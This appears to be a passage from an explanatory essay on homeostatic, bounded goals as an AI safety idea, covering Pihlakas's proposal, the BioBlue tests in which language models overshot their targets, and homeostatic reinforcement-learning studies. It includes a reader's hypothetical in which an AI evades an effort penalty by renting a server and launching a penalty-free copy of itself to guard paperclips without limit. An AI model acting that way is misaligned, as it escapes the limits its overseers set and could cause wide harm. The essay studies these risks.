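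Another problem is that the reward has a maximum but no minimum. Suppose one quantity is stuck about 100 units from its target, and the agent can only reduce the gap slowly. Reducing that gap by one unit raises the reward by 199, while reducing a gap of 5 by one unit raises it by only 9. The agent will neglect its other goals for a long time to make slight progress on this one. Pihlakas recognises this danger and says the agent would sometimes have to abandon a goal it can't reach. The same formula could also make two rivals race if each wants to be 10% ahead of the other, since neither can stay at its target for long.

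### A satisfied agent that keeps building walls

Pihlakas also accepts that some instrumental goals, such as money and protection against future risks, may have no natural limit. An agent that wants to stay at its target has a reason to guard against anything that could move it away. But a small downside should be enough to stop it from adding more safeguards, just as it should stop an animal storing food for winter from making extra caches.

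A reader's comment on Pihlakas's post describes how an AI could get around a penalty on effort. The AI's goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and it incurs a small penalty for every thought and action. Building a fortress around the bin would take too much work, but the AI could rent a server, copy its own code without the penalty, and leave the copy to protect the paperclips with unlimited effort.

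For example, losing all 100 paperclips would bring a penalty of 100², or 10,000. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty is 1. A fortress that lowers the chance to 1 in a million reduces the expected penalty by 0.99. The AI won't build the fortress if the work adds a penalty of 5, but it will launch a helper to build it if launching the helper adds only 0.5. The helper may do a great deal of damage even though the AI's goal is bounded and its own effort is small.

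Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, but says homeostatic goals are necessary for safety, not sufficient. Pihlakas also disputes that the helper would have almost no downside for the agent, because a powerful agent should have several goals and would be accountable for any harm the helper did to them. A well-designed helper would also stop building walls when other goals became more urgent. And someone who orders 100 paperclips usually wants to take them away, so the AI has no reason to guard them forever.

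Taking the paperclips away is a good answer because a task that ends on delivery gives the agent much less to protect, but it works less well for goals that never end, such as keeping people unharmed. The other replies assume that the first agent already cares about the damage its helper might do. Accountability deters the agent only if harm to others lowers its own reward, and it will build a restrained helper only if it has a reason to want restraint. Giving the agent several goals doesn't solve this either, because it can look after the others while its helper works on one.

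### Language models asked to hold a target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can handle bounded goals when instructed to pursue them. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model attempted each task in ten runs of 100 steps. At each step, it read the current amounts, replied with how much to take, and then received a numerical reward.

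| Task | What success requires | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest potatoes that regrow | Take a steady amount that the crop can replace | GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much |
| Keep one quantity near its target | Add when it is low and wait when it is high | Both mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Do the same for each | Both often pushed one quantity far above its target, and sometimes neglected one |
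| Divide up to ten units a step between two stocks, each with diminishing rewards | Keep the stocks roughly equal | Both often put everything into one stock, though less often after a hint to balance them |

The worst failures came in the task with two targets. In one run, GPT-4o mini handled both quantities well for about 40 steps. It then kept adding to the second quantity even when that quantity was above its target of 100, and by step 98 the excess was 229. In another run, it took 15 units of the second quantity, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it was taking 325 at a time. That quantity finished 10,978 above its target, while the other finished 3 above.

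Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report overall failure rates, because they wanted to illustrate kinds of failure, not rank the models. Their annotated files include only runs with failures, and one example of GPT-4o mini with two targets comes from the ninth sheet of its file, so at least nine of its ten runs probably went wrong in some way, though some failures may have been minor. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that some runs across the tasks succeeded to the end, and that a model that began to fail usually did not recover.

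The task itself makes recovery slow because the models could only add to a quantity and had to wait for random changes to bring it down. In the published examples, these changes range from −7 to +5. If every value is equally likely, the quantity falls by an average of 1 per step, so one that is 200 above its target cannot return within a run. But a model that had corrected its mistake would at least have stopped adding more, and these models mostly did not.

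### Why the models drifted

Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider the possible explanation that the models default to maximising when uncertain. They also consider that the models may start to copy the pattern of their own recent answers and lose track of the instructions.

The published runs seem to fit the copying explanation better. In one run of the last task, GPT-4o mini split its ten units 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 2 and 8, 1 and 9, and finally 0 and 10, which it repeated until the end, even though its instructions had said that balance was beneficial. This looks more like continuing a number series than coming to value one stock above everything else. The run that went from 15 to 20 to 25 also looks like a continued series. GPT-4o mini also took too few potatoes in the harvesting task, which is hard to explain if it generally tended to take as much as possible.

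Copying can still do as much harm as maximising. In a similar run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into one stock from step 11 onwards and ended with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. If reward grows with the logarithm of each stock, another unit of the neglected stock would by then have added seven times as much reward as another unit of the larger one.

Copying also doesn't explain why both models did well with a single target, since they could have copied their own answers in that task too. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* leaves open why the failures appear only when a model has several goals.

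Both models date from 2024, and the February 2026 revision of the study still covers only those two. Models released in 2026 are much better at long tasks, so they may fail less often or in different ways.

### A language model has no hunger

These failures do not show that an agent with satiable drives would pursue a goal without limit, because a language model told to hold a target has no such drives. Nothing inside the model runs low when the quantity falls. The quantity and the reward are both numbers in the text it reads, and the reward does not retrain the model during the run. When a rat has eaten enough, signals from its gut help to end the meal whether or not it remembers a target, but the model has to keep applying an instruction that gets further back in the text with every step.

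BioBlue therefore tests how reliably a model follows instructions about limits. It is useful evidence against a simpler version of Pihlakas's proposal, in which a developer just tells an existing model not to overdo things. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest training models with rewards that diminish or that drop off on either side of a target, but their experiments did not test this.

### Agents trained to reduce a drive

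Simulated agents that learn from changes in an internal state resemble animals more closely. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) trained one in a closed two-dimensional world with four resources, each at a fixed place. The agent had six internal variables: its level of each resource, its muscle fatigue and its need for sleep. Its levels changed even when it did nothing, so it could not stay at its setpoint without further effort.

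The agent could walk, run, turn, sleep, or consume a resource when it was close enough. Too much muscle fatigue stopped it from running and then from walking. If it went too long without sleep, it could only sleep. It started with information about how far each variable was from its setpoint, but not about where the resources were or how its actions would affect its body. One neural network learned to predict those effects, and another learned to estimate the total future drive from any position and bodily state.

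After training, the agent could find the resources and identify which one it needed. When it was short of a resource, its estimate of future drive was lower near the source of that resource. Laurencon and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. It shows that an agent can learn to look after a body it does not understand at first, beyond just following an instruction to do so.

The agents' drive may have a weakness, however, because it is the straight-line distance from the setpoint. For a single quantity, that is the kind of drive that let the creature in the earlier tasty-food example eat without stopping. The simulated world had no food of that kind, so the experiment did not test whether the agents would do the same.

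Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, studied how such agents treat others. In their simplest world, one agent controlled all the food, and at each step it could eat or feed its partner. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10% chance of dropping at each step unless the agent ate. When Yoshida and Man trained the agent with the food to look after only its own energy, it rarely fed its partner. Letting it observe the partner's energy made little difference.

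Even when its own energy was high, the agent did best to eat again, because eating removed the small risk of a drop in energy and this world had no penalty for eating too much. When Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own, it began to share. Under their formula, a drop from high to low energy raises an agent's drive by about 2.9, so passing up a meal when energy is high raises its drive by about 0.29 on average. Feeding a partner whose energy is low more than makes up for this, because it now lowers the agent's drive by about 1.5.

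Yoshida and Man found the same thing in two other worlds, where agents moved around and having too much energy also raised their drive. Agents shared only when a partner's need counted as partly their own. An agent that is full may have no use for more food, but being full gives it no reason to feed one that is starving. Bounded goals could therefore limit how much an AI system takes for itself and still leave it indifferent to people.

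Neither study tested for hoarding. Laurencon and colleagues' agent consumed resources on the spot and could never exhaust them, so it had nothing to gain from storing them. Yoshida and Man's mobile agents either carried food or did not, so they could not build up a stock. Keramati and Gutkin's simulations of tasty food come closer to testing for runaway pursuit, and their agents settled above the setpoint. Pihlakas and Kuriakose mention early work in a more complex simulated world, which may indicate that standard reinforcement learning agents share some of the language models' weaknesses.

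A proper test of hoarding would let an agent trained on drive reduction store unlimited food in a world where the supply sometimes fails. Researchers could then make the supply completely reliable and see whether the agent stopped adding to its store once it had learned of the change.
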